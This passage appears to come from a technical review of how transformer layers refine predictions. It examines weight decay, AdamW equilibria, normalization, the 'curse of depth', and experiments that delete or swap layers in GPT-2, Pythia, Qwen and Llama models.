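Even where the match is exact, the layers reduce the error on the examples in the prompt, while the next-token loss is the error on the query. The two usually fall together, since training would otherwise not favor the method. But if the data are noisy and the right answer to the query in the one-dimensional example is 5, the fourth step reduces the error on the two examples and increases the error on the query, because it moves the prediction from 5.25 to 5.63. The false labels in the experiments by Halawi and colleagues create a similar conflict, because a model that fits the examples more closely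 gives more wrong answers.

Other work interprets the layers as taking gradient steps on quantities less directly tied to prediction. *YuriiFormer* (2026) treats attention as a gradient step on an energy that depends on how tokens interact, and the feed-forward part as a step on a second energy that depends on each token separately. A layer could lower both energies without improving the next-token prediction.

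### Updating probabilities when the right answer is known

Nobody knows the true next-token probabilities in natural text, so it is hard to tell whether a latent prediction is as good as the context allows. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) trained small transformers on artificial tasks where the exact probabilities can be calculated from the prompt.

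In one task, each prompt uses a new random one-to-one matching between 20 inputs and 20 outputs. The prompt reveals the pairs one at a time, and the model must predict the output for an input it hasn't seen. After 17 pairs, three outputs are left, and a perfect reasoner would give each a probability of one third. There are about $2.4\times10^{18}$ possible matchings, so the model can't memorize them. The entropy of a six-layer transformer's predictions, a measure of their uncertainty, differed from the exact value by an average of 0.003 bits.

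In another task, the model tracks a process with five hidden states that it can observe only indirectly. The average difference was 0.000075 bits, and it rose to 0.029 bits on sequences two and a half times as long as the training sequences.

These figures describe the final output. Agarwal and colleagues prove that any model flexible enough to reach the lowest possible cross-entropy must produce the exact probabilities, so a good match doesn't show how the model computes them. The exact distribution also changes from one position to the next as the prompt reveals more pairs, whereas iterative inference concerns what happens from one layer to the next at a single position.

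Agarwal and colleagues found that, in the matching task, attention in deeper layers concentrated increasingly on the outputs that were still possible. Removing any single layer increased the error more than tenfold, so every layer was necessary. But the error would also increase this way if the layers performed entirely different operations, none of which improved a running guess.

In the third, more specific test, Agarwal and colleagues trained a linear probe before each attention or feed-forward part to predict the exact entropy from the stream, then applied the same probe after that part had added its update. They report that the feed-forward parts reduced the probe's error most, and conclude that these parts do most of the numerical updating while attention mainly moves information. Because the probe is not retrained after the update, retraining cannot explain the drop in error. However,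 the figure's caption describes both negative and positive values as improvements, so the result is hard to check. The probe also predicts only how uncertain the answer is, not which answers remain possible.

The prompt again defines the target. When it leaves three equally likely outputs, a layer that narrows the prediction from all 20 outputs to those three lowers the average next-token loss from 3.00 to 1.10. The average gradient is then zero, and the prompt contains no further evidence. The gradient for the output that does come next is not zero, because more probability on that output would still lower the loss on this one example. An experiment that measures the angle between a layer's update and that gradient would count a layer that keeps the correct probabilities as making no progress, and one that happens to favor the output that comes next as an improvement.

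## What weight decay, initialization and normalization do to the size of updates

The argument that updates tend to lower the loss holds only if the updates are small compared with the residual stream. Small updates are commonly explained by weight decay, a training rule that shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. As a residual block's weights shrink, so does its update, until the block only passes its input on. Initialization and normalization also affect update size. Some researchers regard the very small updates of late layers as a defect in how transformers train, in which case those updates would be poor evidence of refinement.

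### Shrinking a block towards the identity

Suppose the state of a 20-layer network is a single number. In a plain network where each layer multiplies the state by a weight of 1, decay that reduces the weights by 10% reduces the output to $0.9^{20}$, or 12% of its former value. In a residual network where each layer adds 0.1 times the state to the state itself, the same decay reduces that factor to 0.09, and the output falls from 6.7 to 5.6 times the input, a loss of 17%. With all weights at zero, the plain network outputs zero, while the residual network returns the input unchanged.

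Kaiming He and colleagues used this last fact in 2015 to explain why deep residual networks train well. It also affects the size of updates when something pulls the weights towards zero.

Suppose training minimizes the loss plus $\lambda/2$ times the sum of all squared weights. Let $W_l$ be the last matrix of block $l$, so that multiplying it by $c$ multiplies the update by $c$ (ignoring any constant term). At a minimum, a small change in $c$ cannot reduce the total, which gives

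$$\mathbb{E}\big[F_l(h_l)\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{final}}\big] = -\lambda\,\|W_l\|^2.$$

Here $\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{final}}$ is the gradient of the final loss, backpropagated through the later blocks to the point just after the update, and $\|W_l\|^2$ is the sum of the matrix's squared entries. Without decay, the right-hand side is zero, so the update is perpendicular to this gradient on average. With decay, the update points slightly in a direction that reduces the loss. Making it longer would reduce the loss further, but by less than it would add to the penalty. If an update has no effect on the loss, the left-hand side is zero, so with decay the matrix must also be zero.

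### The AdamW rule

Language models usually train with an optimizer called AdamW, which changes each weight $w$ by the rule

$$w \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,w - \eta\,\hat g,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\hat g$ is a recent average of the gradient divided by the gradient's typical size. According to Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, GPT-3 and Meta's first two LLaMA generations used $\lambda = 0.1$. With a learning rate of 0.001, each step then removes one ten-thousandth of every weight. A weight that received no gradient would lose half its size in about 6,900 steps.

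AdamW doesn't exactly minimize the loss plus a squared penalty. If the penalty were part of the loss, the optimizer would also divide the penalty's gradient by the typical gradient size, so weights with large gradients would decay less. Kobayashi and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, AdamW has the same stationary points as a penalized loss with a different $\lambda$. The penalty is therefore a useful first approximation.

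### Many small updates or a few large ones

A penalty on large weights may make a network spread its work over many small updates, depending on how many weights multiply together to form each update. Suppose $L$ updates, each a single number $a_i$, must add up to $c$.

If each update $a_i$ is a single weight, the weight decay penalty is $\sum a_i^2$. When the $L$ updates must sum to a fixed total $c$, this penalty is smallest at $a_i = c/L$, so weight decay favors spreading the total evenly across the updates.

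If each $a_i$ is a product of two weights, $a_i = u_i v_i$, the penalty is $\sum (u_i^2 + v_i^2)$. For a given $a_i$, the smallest value of $u_i^2 + v_i^2$ is $2|a_i|$, reached when the two weights have the same magnitude. The smallest total penalty is therefore $2\sum|a_i|$. If the updates all have the same sign, this equals $2|c|$ however the network divides the total $c$ among them.

With three factors, the smallest penalty for one update is $3|a_i|^{2/3}$. This rises steeply near zero and then flattens, so many small updates have a larger total penalty than one large update with the same sum. The table compares the penalties for updates that sum to 1.

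| Each update is | Least penalty for size $a$ | One update of 1 | Ten updates of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| one weight | $a^2$ | 1 | 0.1 |
| a product of two weights | $2\lvert a\rvert$ | 2 | 2 |
| a product of three weights | $3\lvert a\rvert^{2/3}$ | 3 | 6.5 |

Transformer blocks resemble the lower two rows. The original feed-forward part has two matrices, and doubling both quadruples its output, as with a product of two weights. Attention also has two matrices that scale its output, one that produces the values and one that writes the result to the stream. The query and key matrices determine which positions it draws on. Many newer models use gated feed-forward parts, in which a third matrix produces factors that multiply the internal units. Scaling all three matrices by the same factor multiplies the output by roughly the cube of that factor, so weight decay should slightly favor concentrating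 the work in fewer blocks.

This calculation describes a toy sum, not trained models, and it ignores that each block receives what earlier blocks have written. But it undercuts the idea that weight decay by itself makes a transformer take many small steps.

Weight decay discourages blocks from cancelling each other's updates. If each update is the product of two weights, updates of +1.5 and −0.5 add up to 1 but incur a penalty of 4, compared with 2 for updates of the same sign that add up to 1. Removing old content from the stream therefore has to reduce the loss enough to offset the extra penalty.

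### Fewer directions

Kobayashi and colleagues prove the corresponding result for matrices. Let $M = AB^\top$ be the product of two matrices in an attention head. The singular values of $M$ are the factors by which it stretches its input along different directions, and their sum is its nuclear norm. For a given $M$, the smallest possible value of $\tfrac12(\|A\|^2+\|B\|^2)$ is this nuclear norm. They show that a squared penalty on $A$ and $B$ has the same local minima as a nuclear norm penalty on $M$, with the rank of $M$ limited by the dimensions of $A$ and $B$. Splitting $M$ into $L$ equal parts, one per block, doesn't change the total of the nuclear norms, so the two-factor result holds here too.

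The nuclear norm penalty removes weak directions. In a simple linear problem that Kobayashi and colleagues solve exactly, decay of strength $\lambda$ reduces a singular value $s$ to $s-\lambda$, or to zero if $s$ is smaller than $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.3$, the values 1, 0.5 and 0.2 become 0.7, 0.2 and 0. If the layer were a single matrix, the same decay would divide all three values by 1.3 and keep every direction.

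To test this in language models, they trained transformers with 125 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, varying the decay separately for attention and feed-forward weights. They measured rank as the share of singular values needed to reach 95% of their sum. In attention, rank fell markedly as decay increased. Test perplexity was 12.00 with no decay, 11.92 with a decay of 0.1 on the attention weights alone, and 11.72 with the same decay on the feed-forward weights alone. The best setting was 0.1 for attention and 0.25 for feed-forward weights, which gave a perplexity of 11.52. Raising the attention decay to 0.25 as well increased perplexity to 11.58.

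*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) also found that weight decay reduced the rank of attention in the more recent OLMo models. In those models, lower rank went with better performance up to a decay of 0.6. These results show that decay simplifies updates, but not that it makes them small, because a head that writes along only a few directions can still write long vectors.

### Weights settle where decay balances the gradient steps

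Under AdamW, the size of a matrix may depend more on the training settings than on how useful the matrix is. Because the optimizer divides each gradient by its typical size, a step changes a matrix with $K$ rows and $C$ columns by a length proportional to $\eta\sqrt{KC}$. If successive steps point in unrelated directions, they increase $\|W\|^2$ by an amount proportional to $\eta^2KC$ per step, while decay reduces it by about $2\eta\lambda\|W\|^2$. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, give the point of balance as

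$$\|W\| \approx \sqrt{KC\,\eta/\lambda}.$$

After long training at fixed settings, a typical weight has size $\sqrt{\eta/\lambda}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the weight decay. This is 0.1 for a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 0.1. Quadrupling the decay halves the weights. The formula is exact only for weights whose scale doesn't affect the network's output.

This formula doesn't include the loss. A block that receives only gradient noise still takes steps of normal length, because the optimizer rescales the noise. Its weights therefore settle at about the same size as a useful block's, whereas under the penalty argument they should vanish. This is a serious weakness in the claim that a block's update stays large only if it lowers the loss enough to offset the penalty.

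Even if weight decay and noise fix the size of a matrix, training may still lengthen useful updates by aligning the weights with their inputs. Kosson and colleagues define a matrix's alignment as the length of its output divided by the product of its own size and the length of its input. Alignment is about $1/\sqrt{C}$ for random weights, where $C$ is the width, and at most 1. At a width of 2,048, a matrix whose weights match its inputs could produce an output up to 45 times as long as that of a random matrix of the same size.

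### Learned gains and the common scale

Developers commonly exempt the learned scales in normalization, called gains, from weight decay, so a gain can double to make up for a matrix that has shrunk by half.

Kosson and colleagues observed this in Llama-style models with about a billion parameters. They raised the decay and lowered the learning rate, keeping $\eta\lambda$ constant, and tracked one block. The gain offset the changes in the query matrix almost perfectly, so the queries kept their length. But the block has only one such gain for its query, key and value matrices, and none before the matrix that writes to the stream. The length of the attention output still depended strongly on the decay. In the feed-forward part, the input to the nonlinearity also stayed roughly constant while the output did not.

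The final loss hardly changed across these runs, perhaps partly because the output of a pre-norm transformer doesn't depend on the overall scale of its stream. If the embedding and every update are multiplied by the same number $k$, each normalization divides $k$ out again, so every block receives the same input as before and the final scores are identical. Weight decay could therefore shrink the embedding and all updates tenfold without making any update smaller relative to the stream.

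Kosson and colleagues kept the embedding's training settings fixed, so shorter updates may also have become smaller relative to the embedding, at least in the early blocks. They measured the absolute length of the block's output, which isn't enough to tell whether this happened.

*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) notes that a large residual stream does almost no harm in the forward pass of a pre-norm model but does affect the gradients. It also describes weight decay as driving the growth of massive activations, a small number of extreme entries in the stream, so decay doesn't shrink everything in the stream.

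### Training with different amounts of decay

In *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026) varied weight decay while holding the learning rate and other settings fixed. They trained 16-layer models with 1.2 billion parameters on 5 billion tokens. As weight decay increased, the variance of the entries in the last residual stream vector fell steadily.

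They also derive a bound on the variance of a linear layer's output after $t$ steps. The bound has two terms, $(1-\eta\lambda)^{2t}$ for what remains of the initial weights and $\eta\sigma^2/\lambda$ for the accumulated gradient noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Both shrink with more decay, and the second contains the same ratio $\eta/\lambda$ as the equilibrium formula. The derivation assumes that the gradients average zero and don't depend on the weights, so it describes a layer that accumulates noise and learns nothing. Muhtar and colleagues present it as one possible effect of decay, not a complete model.

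Three further scores describe how the layers (attention and feed-forward part together) depend on one another. The first is the relative change in later updates, scaled for depth, from skipping a layer. The second is the relative change in loss from swapping two layers. The third is the share of layers where replacing the layer with the best linear map raises the loss by more than 10%.

| Decay | Perplexity | Effect on later layers | Effect of swapping | Layers a linear map can't replace |
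|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.63 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 75% |
| 0.01 | 15.20 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 14.83 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 81% |
| 1.0 | 15.55 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 69% |
| 3.0 | 773.42 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 63% |

As weight decay rose from 0 to 0.1, perplexity improved, but skipping or swapping layers did more damage, so the layers had become more dependent on one another and less interchangeable. We would expect the opposite if decay mainly turned blocks into small, similar refinement steps. The last column is weaker evidence, since 75% and 81% of 16 layers are 12 and 13 layers, a difference of only one. At a decay of 3.0, the model had collapsed, so we can learn little about normal training from its scores.

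The variance of the final stream measures its absolute size, so it can fall while relative update sizes stay the same. No published experiment appears to have varied weight decay and reported relative update size, although this would be easy to add. It would require measuring $\|F_l(h_l)\|/\|h_l\|$ for every block in models that differ only in $\lambda$, both with and without decay on the embedding. For now, the claim that weight decay causes small relative updates rests on the penalty argument, which AdamW, gains and normalization all weaken.

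### Initialization

Updates can also be small because they start small. At the beginning of training, the weights are random and the updates are nearly uncorrelated, so their squared lengths roughly add. A model with $N$ layers has $2N$ attention and feed-forward blocks in total, and if each adds a vector of length 1, the sum has a length of about $\sqrt{2N}$. Multiplying every update by $1/\sqrt{2N}$, which is about 0.10 for a 48-layer model, keeps the length of the sum near 1. *OneTrans-V2* (2026) describes a product-recommendation transformer that uses such a multiplier. GPT-2 and several later language models instead scaled down some of the initial weights.

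Training changes every block's update to reduce the same loss, so these changes are correlated and their sum grows in proportion to $N$. The multiplier cancels only a factor of $\sqrt N$, so *OneTrans-V2* also divides the learning rate by $\sqrt N$ as depth increases.

A fixed multiplier acts throughout training, but weight decay gradually erases the initial weights. At a constant learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 0.1, about 14% of an initial weight remains after 20,000 steps and less than 0.01% after 100,000. Muhtar and colleagues compared ordinary and scaled initialization in a 16-layer model. Scaling reduced the final variance of the residual stream from about 3,000 to about 2,000, but the loss was nearly the same (2.70 and 2.71). The share of layers that a linear map couldn't replace was also nearly the same, so scaling had no obvious effect on how the model used its layers.

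### A stream that grows with depth

The relative size of an update also depends on the norm of the residual stream. In GPT-2 XL, this norm grows by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, or almost fivefold in total. It grows similarly in many other models, although in some EleutherAI models it shrinks over part of the network.

Pre-norm gives every block an input of standard size, however long the stream has become. If the blocks' weights and gains were similar at every depth, their updates would have similar lengths and so would shrink relative to the growing stream. Suppose 99 updates of length 1 are added to an initial vector of length 1. If all these vectors are perpendicular to each other, the stream has a length of 10, and another update of length 1 is 10% as long as the stream. If they all point the same way, the stream has a length of 100, and the next update is only 1% as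 long.

GPT-2 XL departs from this pattern because its later blocks write longer vectors. Growth of 4.5% per layer requires an update at least 4.5% as long as the stream if it points along the stream, and about 30% as long if it is perpendicular. Because the growth rate is steady over much of the network, updates there don't shrink relative to the stream. Older content still becomes a smaller share of the stream. Unless later blocks reinforce it, a vector written at layer 5 has about a fifth of its original share by layer 41.

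Larger updates may help the model by making old content a smaller share of the stream without having to remove it. Removing it would require writing its exact negative, which is hard for a block that receives only a normalized copy of the stream. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) similarly argues that a block must write a vector about as long as the accumulated stream to overwrite it. The paper attributes the larger outputs mainly to the learned gains, since weight decay limits the size of the weight matrices.

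Muhtar and colleagues found a different pattern in models with 16 and 32 layers during about the first 1,500 steps of training. The variance of the stream grew substantially with depth, but the variance of the attention and feed-forward outputs grew only moderately, so updates in later layers were small relative to the stream. These models may not have trained long enough to develop the larger gains of a fully trained network. But Csordás and colleagues found that relative update size also dropped sharply about halfway through the layers of Llama 3.1 70B, which had finished training. GPT-2 XL is therefore not a reliable guide to how update sizes change with depth in newer models.

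### The curse of depth

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* that the small effect of late layers is a failure of training. In their view, pre-norm lets the stream grow until deep blocks can hardly change it, so nearly half of the layers in some models do less than they should. Both this account and iterative inference predict small late updates, but they differ on whether a better-trained model would have them too.

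The argument starts from the derivative of a pre-norm block, which describes how its output responds to a small change in the stream:

$$\frac{\partial h_{l+1}}{\partial h_l} = I + \frac{\partial F_l}{\partial\,\mathrm{LN}(h_l)}\cdot\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{LN}(h_l)}{\partial h_l}.$$

The identity $I$ comes from the skip connection. Normalization divides the stream by its spread $\sigma_l$, so the last factor is proportional to $1/\sigma_l$. If the spread is ten times larger, the same change in the stream has a tenth of the effect on the block's input, and the derivative is closer to the identity.

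Sun and colleagues prove that, for independent random weights, the variance $\sigma_l^2$ grows at least linearly and at most exponentially with depth. If it grows exponentially, the combined sensitivity of all layers has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the number of layers, so very deep layers would do almost nothing.

Their own growth formula, which multiplies the variance by about $1 + 1/\sigma_l$ at each layer, gives a less drastic result. Taken as an exact rule, it means $\sigma_{l+1}^2 = \sigma_l^2 + \sigma_l$, so the standard deviation increases by about one half per layer and the variance grows with the square of depth. Each block's deviation from the identity still shrinks as $1/l$, but the sum of these deviations has no upper limit. The stream in GPT-2 XL grows exponentially, but its later blocks also write longer vectors, whereas the proof assumes that the constants describing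 the blocks are the same at every depth.

Measurements support the general tendency. Sun and colleagues found that in Llama 2 7B, the derivatives of deeper blocks increasingly resemble the identity. They also measured the angle between stream vectors at different layers, as a fraction of 180 degrees. In Llama 2 13B, this angle approached zero over the last third of the network. In Qwen3-8B, nearly half of the layers were within 0.2 of the preceding one. An angle of 0.2 is 36 degrees, and turning a vector that far takes an update at least 59% as long as the vector, so this criterion is fairly loose. Removing late layers did little damage to pre-norm models but considerable damage to the post-norm BERT-Large.

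Muhtar and colleagues trained models of four depths with the same width and number of training tokens. As depth rose from 12 to 32 layers, perplexity fell only from 13.72 to 13.47. They count a layer as effective if a linear map couldn't replace it, and the number of effective layers rose from 12 to 18. They class the other 14 layers of the 32-layer model as having low effectiveness.

This test doesn't distinguish wasted layers from layers that refine the prediction. A layer that adjusts the prediction in a nearly linear way can improve it and still be easy to replace with a linear map. The threshold is also high for a deep model. A perplexity of 13.47 corresponds to a loss of 2.60, so a layer counts as effective only if replacing it raises the loss by at least 0.26. If 32 layers contributed equally to reducing the loss from the 10.8 of a uniform guess, each would account for about 0.26.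 A layer that contributed that much could just miss the threshold, even if the linear map preserved none of its effect. Muhtar and colleagues report that the trends hold at thresholds of 5% and 20%, and that most layers fall clearly on one side or the other.

### Testing the remedies

If small late updates are a defect, correcting the cause should produce better models. Sun and colleagues propose *LayerNorm Scaling*, which multiplies the normalized input of layer $l$ by $1/\sqrt l$. In their theory, the variance then grows more slowly than the square of depth. They report that the method outperformed earlier normalization and scaling methods in models with 130 million to 7 billion parameters. It worked less well when combined with scaled initialization, so they recommend using only one of the two.

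This scaling doesn't obviously make late updates larger relative to the stream. In the earlier example of perpendicular updates, if the scaling gives update $l$ a length of $1/\sqrt l$ instead of 1, the stream before update 100 is about 2.5 long instead of 10. But the update shrinks from 1 to 0.1, so its relative size falls from 10% to 4%. A learned gain of $\sqrt l$ would cancel the scaling, so the method doesn't change which functions the model can represent, only where training starts and how it proceeds.

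*Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* retested LayerNorm Scaling with much longer training. Sun and colleagues trained the models in their size comparison on 20 billion tokens, while the retest used 200 billion for a 360-million-parameter model and 400 billion for a 1.7-billion-parameter model. In the smaller model, scaling reduced the held-out loss from 2.18 to 2.16. In the larger model, the loss was 1.97 with scaling and 1.96 without. Scaling raised the larger model's score on a set of artificial reasoning tasks from 34.8% to 44.4%, but lowered its score on math word problems from 13.8% to 11.0%. With scaling, the larger model also depended less on its later layers. The early advantage of scaling may fade as the gains adapt, although the two studies also differ in other ways.

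The same work has better evidence for unused capacity. Its experiments started with a shallow model and, during training, repeatedly inserted copies of the middle layers, which then trained separately. At 1.7 billion parameters, the better of two insertion methods matched the ordinary model's loss of 1.96 and raised the score on math word problems from 13.8% to 18.6%. On one reasoning task, the ordinary model reached its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models kept improving up to the last layer. The ordinary model's late layers could therefore have improved its reasoning without lowering its average next-token loss, so a model can be close to the best loss for its size and still leave some of its depth unused.

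Other remedies restrict the stream more directly. Peri-LN normalizes each block's output as well as its input, and *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (2026) replaces the usual normalization with a bounded function intended to limit growth. *LayerRoPE* (2026) compared several designs in models with up to 512 layers. Post-norm training failed from 192 layers on, and both Peri-LN and LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96. Ordinary pre-norm kept improving up to 256 layers but got worse at 512. The paper's own method, which widens the stream instead of damping it, improved almost throughout, and the ranking held after the learning rate was tuned for each design. The 512-layer results come from a single run per method. Still, the comparison suggests that growth of the stream may not be the main obstacle at extreme depth, because two methods designed to limit it got worse at shallower depths than ordinary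 pre-norm did.

Muhtar and colleagues recommend more weight decay for deep models, along with longer training texts and two architectural changes. In a 32-layer model with 1.2 billion parameters, raising the decay from 0.1 to 0.3 increased average accuracy on two benchmarks from 40.0% to 41.4%, but a decay of 1.0 was too high. They also report a higher share of layers that a linear map can't replace, which again conflicts with the idea that decay helps by pushing blocks towards the identity. They argue that decay keeps the norm of the stream small, so later blocks can change it more.

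### Length along the stream and across it

Relative update size also combines two different effects. He, Zhang and Yan (2026), in *Disentangling Representation Evolution in Transformers through Directional Decomposition*, split each update into a part parallel to the current stream and a part perpendicular to it:

$$h_{l+1} = (1+\alpha_l)\,h_l + F_l^{\perp}.$$

The parallel part only rescales the stream by $1+\alpha_l$, and the perpendicular part turns it. If a stream of length 10 receives an update with a parallel part of 2 and a perpendicular part of 1, the relative update size is 22%, but the stream turns by less than 5 degrees. The next normalization removes the change in length. The parallel part still matters indirectly, because a longer stream makes every later update relatively smaller.

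He, Zhang and Yan found substantial parallel parts in all the trained models they examined. They then scaled the parallel and perpendicular parts separately in every layer of Qwen3-1.7B, without retraining. Even small changes to the perpendicular part raised perplexity steeply. Removing it raised perplexity by tens of thousands for the attention updates and by millions for the feed-forward updates. Changes to the parallel part had much less effect, although the feed-forward updates were sensitive to large ones.

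The extreme result for the perpendicular part is almost inevitable, because without that part attention can only lengthen or shorten the stream at each position and can't add information from earlier words in any other direction. The sensitivity to small changes is more informative. A slightly shorter perpendicular part still points the right way, so this sensitivity suggests that later blocks rely on fairly exact proportions between the updates.

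He, Zhang and Yan made a more selective edit to the values that attention collects before it writes to the stream. They took the part that came from other positions and removed its component parallel to the current token's own value. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks fell by 1.5 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B and by 0.1 points in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. When they also removed the token's own contribution, accuracy fell by 8 to 10 points.

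They then trained models with 296 million to 2.7 billion parameters from scratch with parallel parts of attention suppressed. Benchmark results improved at every size tested, and the version that acted on the values also lowered the validation loss. Ordinary training had apparently left components in attention that were of little use or even slightly harmful. If the size of each part of an update depended on how useful it was, these components should have been much smaller.

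## Removing layers, swapping them and weakening the skip connection

Deleting a block from a residual network means setting its update to zero, so that

$$h_{l+1} = h_l.$$

When a block is removed from a transformer, the stream passes on unchanged, and the next block receives its usual input minus one update. If that update was a tenth as long as the stream, the next block's input changes by about a tenth. In a plain network, which has no skip connections, a layer's output is the whole input of the next layer, so no neutral value can replace it. The layers on either side can still be connected if their vectors have the same size, but the upper layer then receives a vector in the wrong format.

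Setting a block's output to zero isn't always a neutral change, even in a residual network. If a block adds (0, 2) on every input, as in one of the toy cases, deleting it ruins the prediction even though its output doesn't depend on the text. Some researchers therefore replace a block's output with its average output, or with its output on an unrelated text (*resample ablation*).

### From image networks to Pythia

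Veit and colleagues deleted blocks from a trained 54-block residual network for CIFAR-10. They hadn't randomly dropped blocks during training, so the network wasn't prepared for the deletions. For comparison, they trained a 15-layer network without skip connections, modeled on VGG, an older image classifier. They gave all its layers the same width so that they could remove any of them. Removing any one layer reduced this network's accuracy to chance. In the residual network, removing a block made a noticeable difference only if the block changed the vector size, and even then the effect was modest. With ten blocks removed, the error was around 20%. When they swapped random pairs of blocks instead, the error rose smoothly with how much the order had changed.

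The comparison is slightly uneven, because one layer is a fifteenth of the plain network and one block is only a 54th of the residual network. But a fall to chance accuracy is far out of proportion to removing a fifteenth of the layers.

Belrose and colleagues repeated the deletion test on Pythia 6.9B, replacing each of its 32 layers in turn with the identity function. Only the first layer was crucial, and deleting any other barely raised perplexity.

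### Deleting and swapping layers in eight language models

The most detailed study of this kind is *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* by Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024). They tested four GPT-2 models with 12 to 48 layers and four Pythia models with 24 or 32. The eight models range from 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A layer is again an attention part and a feed-forward part together.

The swap test reversed the order of two adjacent layers, for example 1-2-4-3-5. The deletion test left out layer 3 instead, giving 1-2-4-5. The researchers ran both tests at every depth without retraining, and compared the altered model's predictions with the original's on text from the Pile, a large public collection.

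After a layer was deleted or swapped, the models kept 72% to 95% of their original top-1 accuracy, which Lad and colleagues measure as the share of positions where the altered and original models rank the same token first. This range evidently excludes the first layer, since deleting or swapping it was catastrophic in every model. The damaged models spread their probability over many tokens instead of getting stuck on one. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in some models, but GPT-2 largely kept its predictions. Deleting or swapping middle layers did little damage, and results on three standard benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

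In the middle of the network, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one. Lad and colleagues suggest that some of the operations commute, meaning that their order doesn't matter. But we would expect this result in any network with small updates. Deleting the first of two layers removes $F_1(h)$ itself. Swapping them keeps both updates and changes only how each responds to the other. To first order, the result changes by

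$$F_2'(h)\,F_1(h) - F_1'(h)\,F_2(h),$$

where $F'$ is the derivative of the update with respect to the stream. Suppose each update is a tenth as long as the stream and changes by at most a tenth of any change in its input. Deletion then shifts the stream by 10% of its length, but a swap shifts it by at most 2%. Tolerance to swapping neighbors therefore says little about what the layers do.

It isn't universal, though. Balef and colleagues report that transformers for tabular data are more sensitive to swapped layers than language models are.

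### Four proposed stages of inference

Removing or swapping layers does more harm near the start and end of a language model than in the middle, which led Lad and colleagues to propose that the model works in four stages. They looked for signs of these stages in GPT-2 and Pythia, and also in Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.2 and Microsoft's Phi.

The first stage, *detokenization*, combines tokens that belong to the same word or name. Early layers attend mostly to nearby tokens. In Pythia 2.8B, one head in layer 2 attends from the last token of a long word, such as "refurbishments", back to its first. Lad and colleagues regard the first layer as an extension of the embedding, which would explain why the rest of the network doesn't work without it. They describe this layer as depending only on the current token, which can't be strictly true because the layer contains attention.

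In the second stage, *feature engineering*, the model computes properties of the text without yet turning them into a prediction. Lad and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each layer to tell whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, where the logit lens still gave very uncertain predictions.

*Prediction ensembling* begins around the midpoint of the model. Feed-forward units that raise the scores of particular tokens become more common there and are densest at about 85% of the depth, while the logit lens distribution approaches the model's final output. To test whether these units work together, Lad and colleagues trained classifiers to predict from the units' activity whether the next token would end in "-ing". Groups of units did better than single units, and sometimes better than the model's own top prediction. The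 classifiers were trained for this specific task, so comparing them with the model is less informative than comparing groups with single units.

The last stage, *residual sharpening*, narrows the distribution. In the final layers, units that lower the scores of particular tokens outnumber units that raise them, and the feed-forward updates get larger.

Lad and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between stages are approximate, that stages may overlap within a layer, and that individual tokens may not follow the average pattern. If the scheme is roughly right, latent predictions improve mainly in the second half of the network. The strong reading of iterative inference could then hold at most within a stage, because different stages perform different operations, such as joining the pieces of a word or suppressing unlikely tokens.

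### Reasoning and arithmetic suffer more

A model can lose a skill while its average perplexity barely changes. If one token in a thousand depends on arithmetic, and removing layers raises the loss on those tokens by 3, the average loss rises by 0.003 and perplexity by only 0.3%.

In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025), Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues deleted single layers from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Deleting layer 23 of Qwen, or layer 15 or 18 of Llama, cut accuracy on math problems by 60% to 80%. The largest drops on trivia questions were between 10% and 30%. Qwen still wrote fluently without layer 23. The same layers were critical in the base models and in versions with further training, including reinforcement learning on math.

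*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, extended the test to code and summaries. Deleting certain layers sharply reduced scores on programming tasks as well as math, while summaries stayed largely stable. The code had more unbalanced parentheses, and the math contained arithmetic errors such as 32 × 6 = 364.

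When a model has to write a long solution, removing layers gives it more chances to make a mistake. If the removal changes the top-ranked token at 5% of positions, and the changes are independent, a 100-token answer stays the same only 0.6% of the time. To test whether this was the whole explanation, Shrestha and colleagues used 200 questions with single-digit answers, such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?", and checked only the first token of the reply. Llama's accuracy still fell substantially when they removed layers near the middle, so the removal had also made the model worse at the arithmetic itself.

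Retraining recovered only part of the lost performance. After Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers, Llama solved 0.9% of grade-school math problems. Fine-tuning all its weights on the original model's solutions raised this to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% before the removal. For Qwen, fine-tuning raised the score from 2.1% to 65.2%, compared with 89.4% originally. With more general training data, Llama recovered nearly 90% of its original performance on classification tasks but only 63.4% on tasks that require it to write out an answer.

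They also tested Minitron, a publicly released model made by removing half of Llama-3.1-8B's layers and then training on about 94 billion tokens. It got 13% of the simple arithmetic questions right, while the original got 58%. The loss may not be permanent, because Minitron's developers reported better results after further training that the released version didn't receive.

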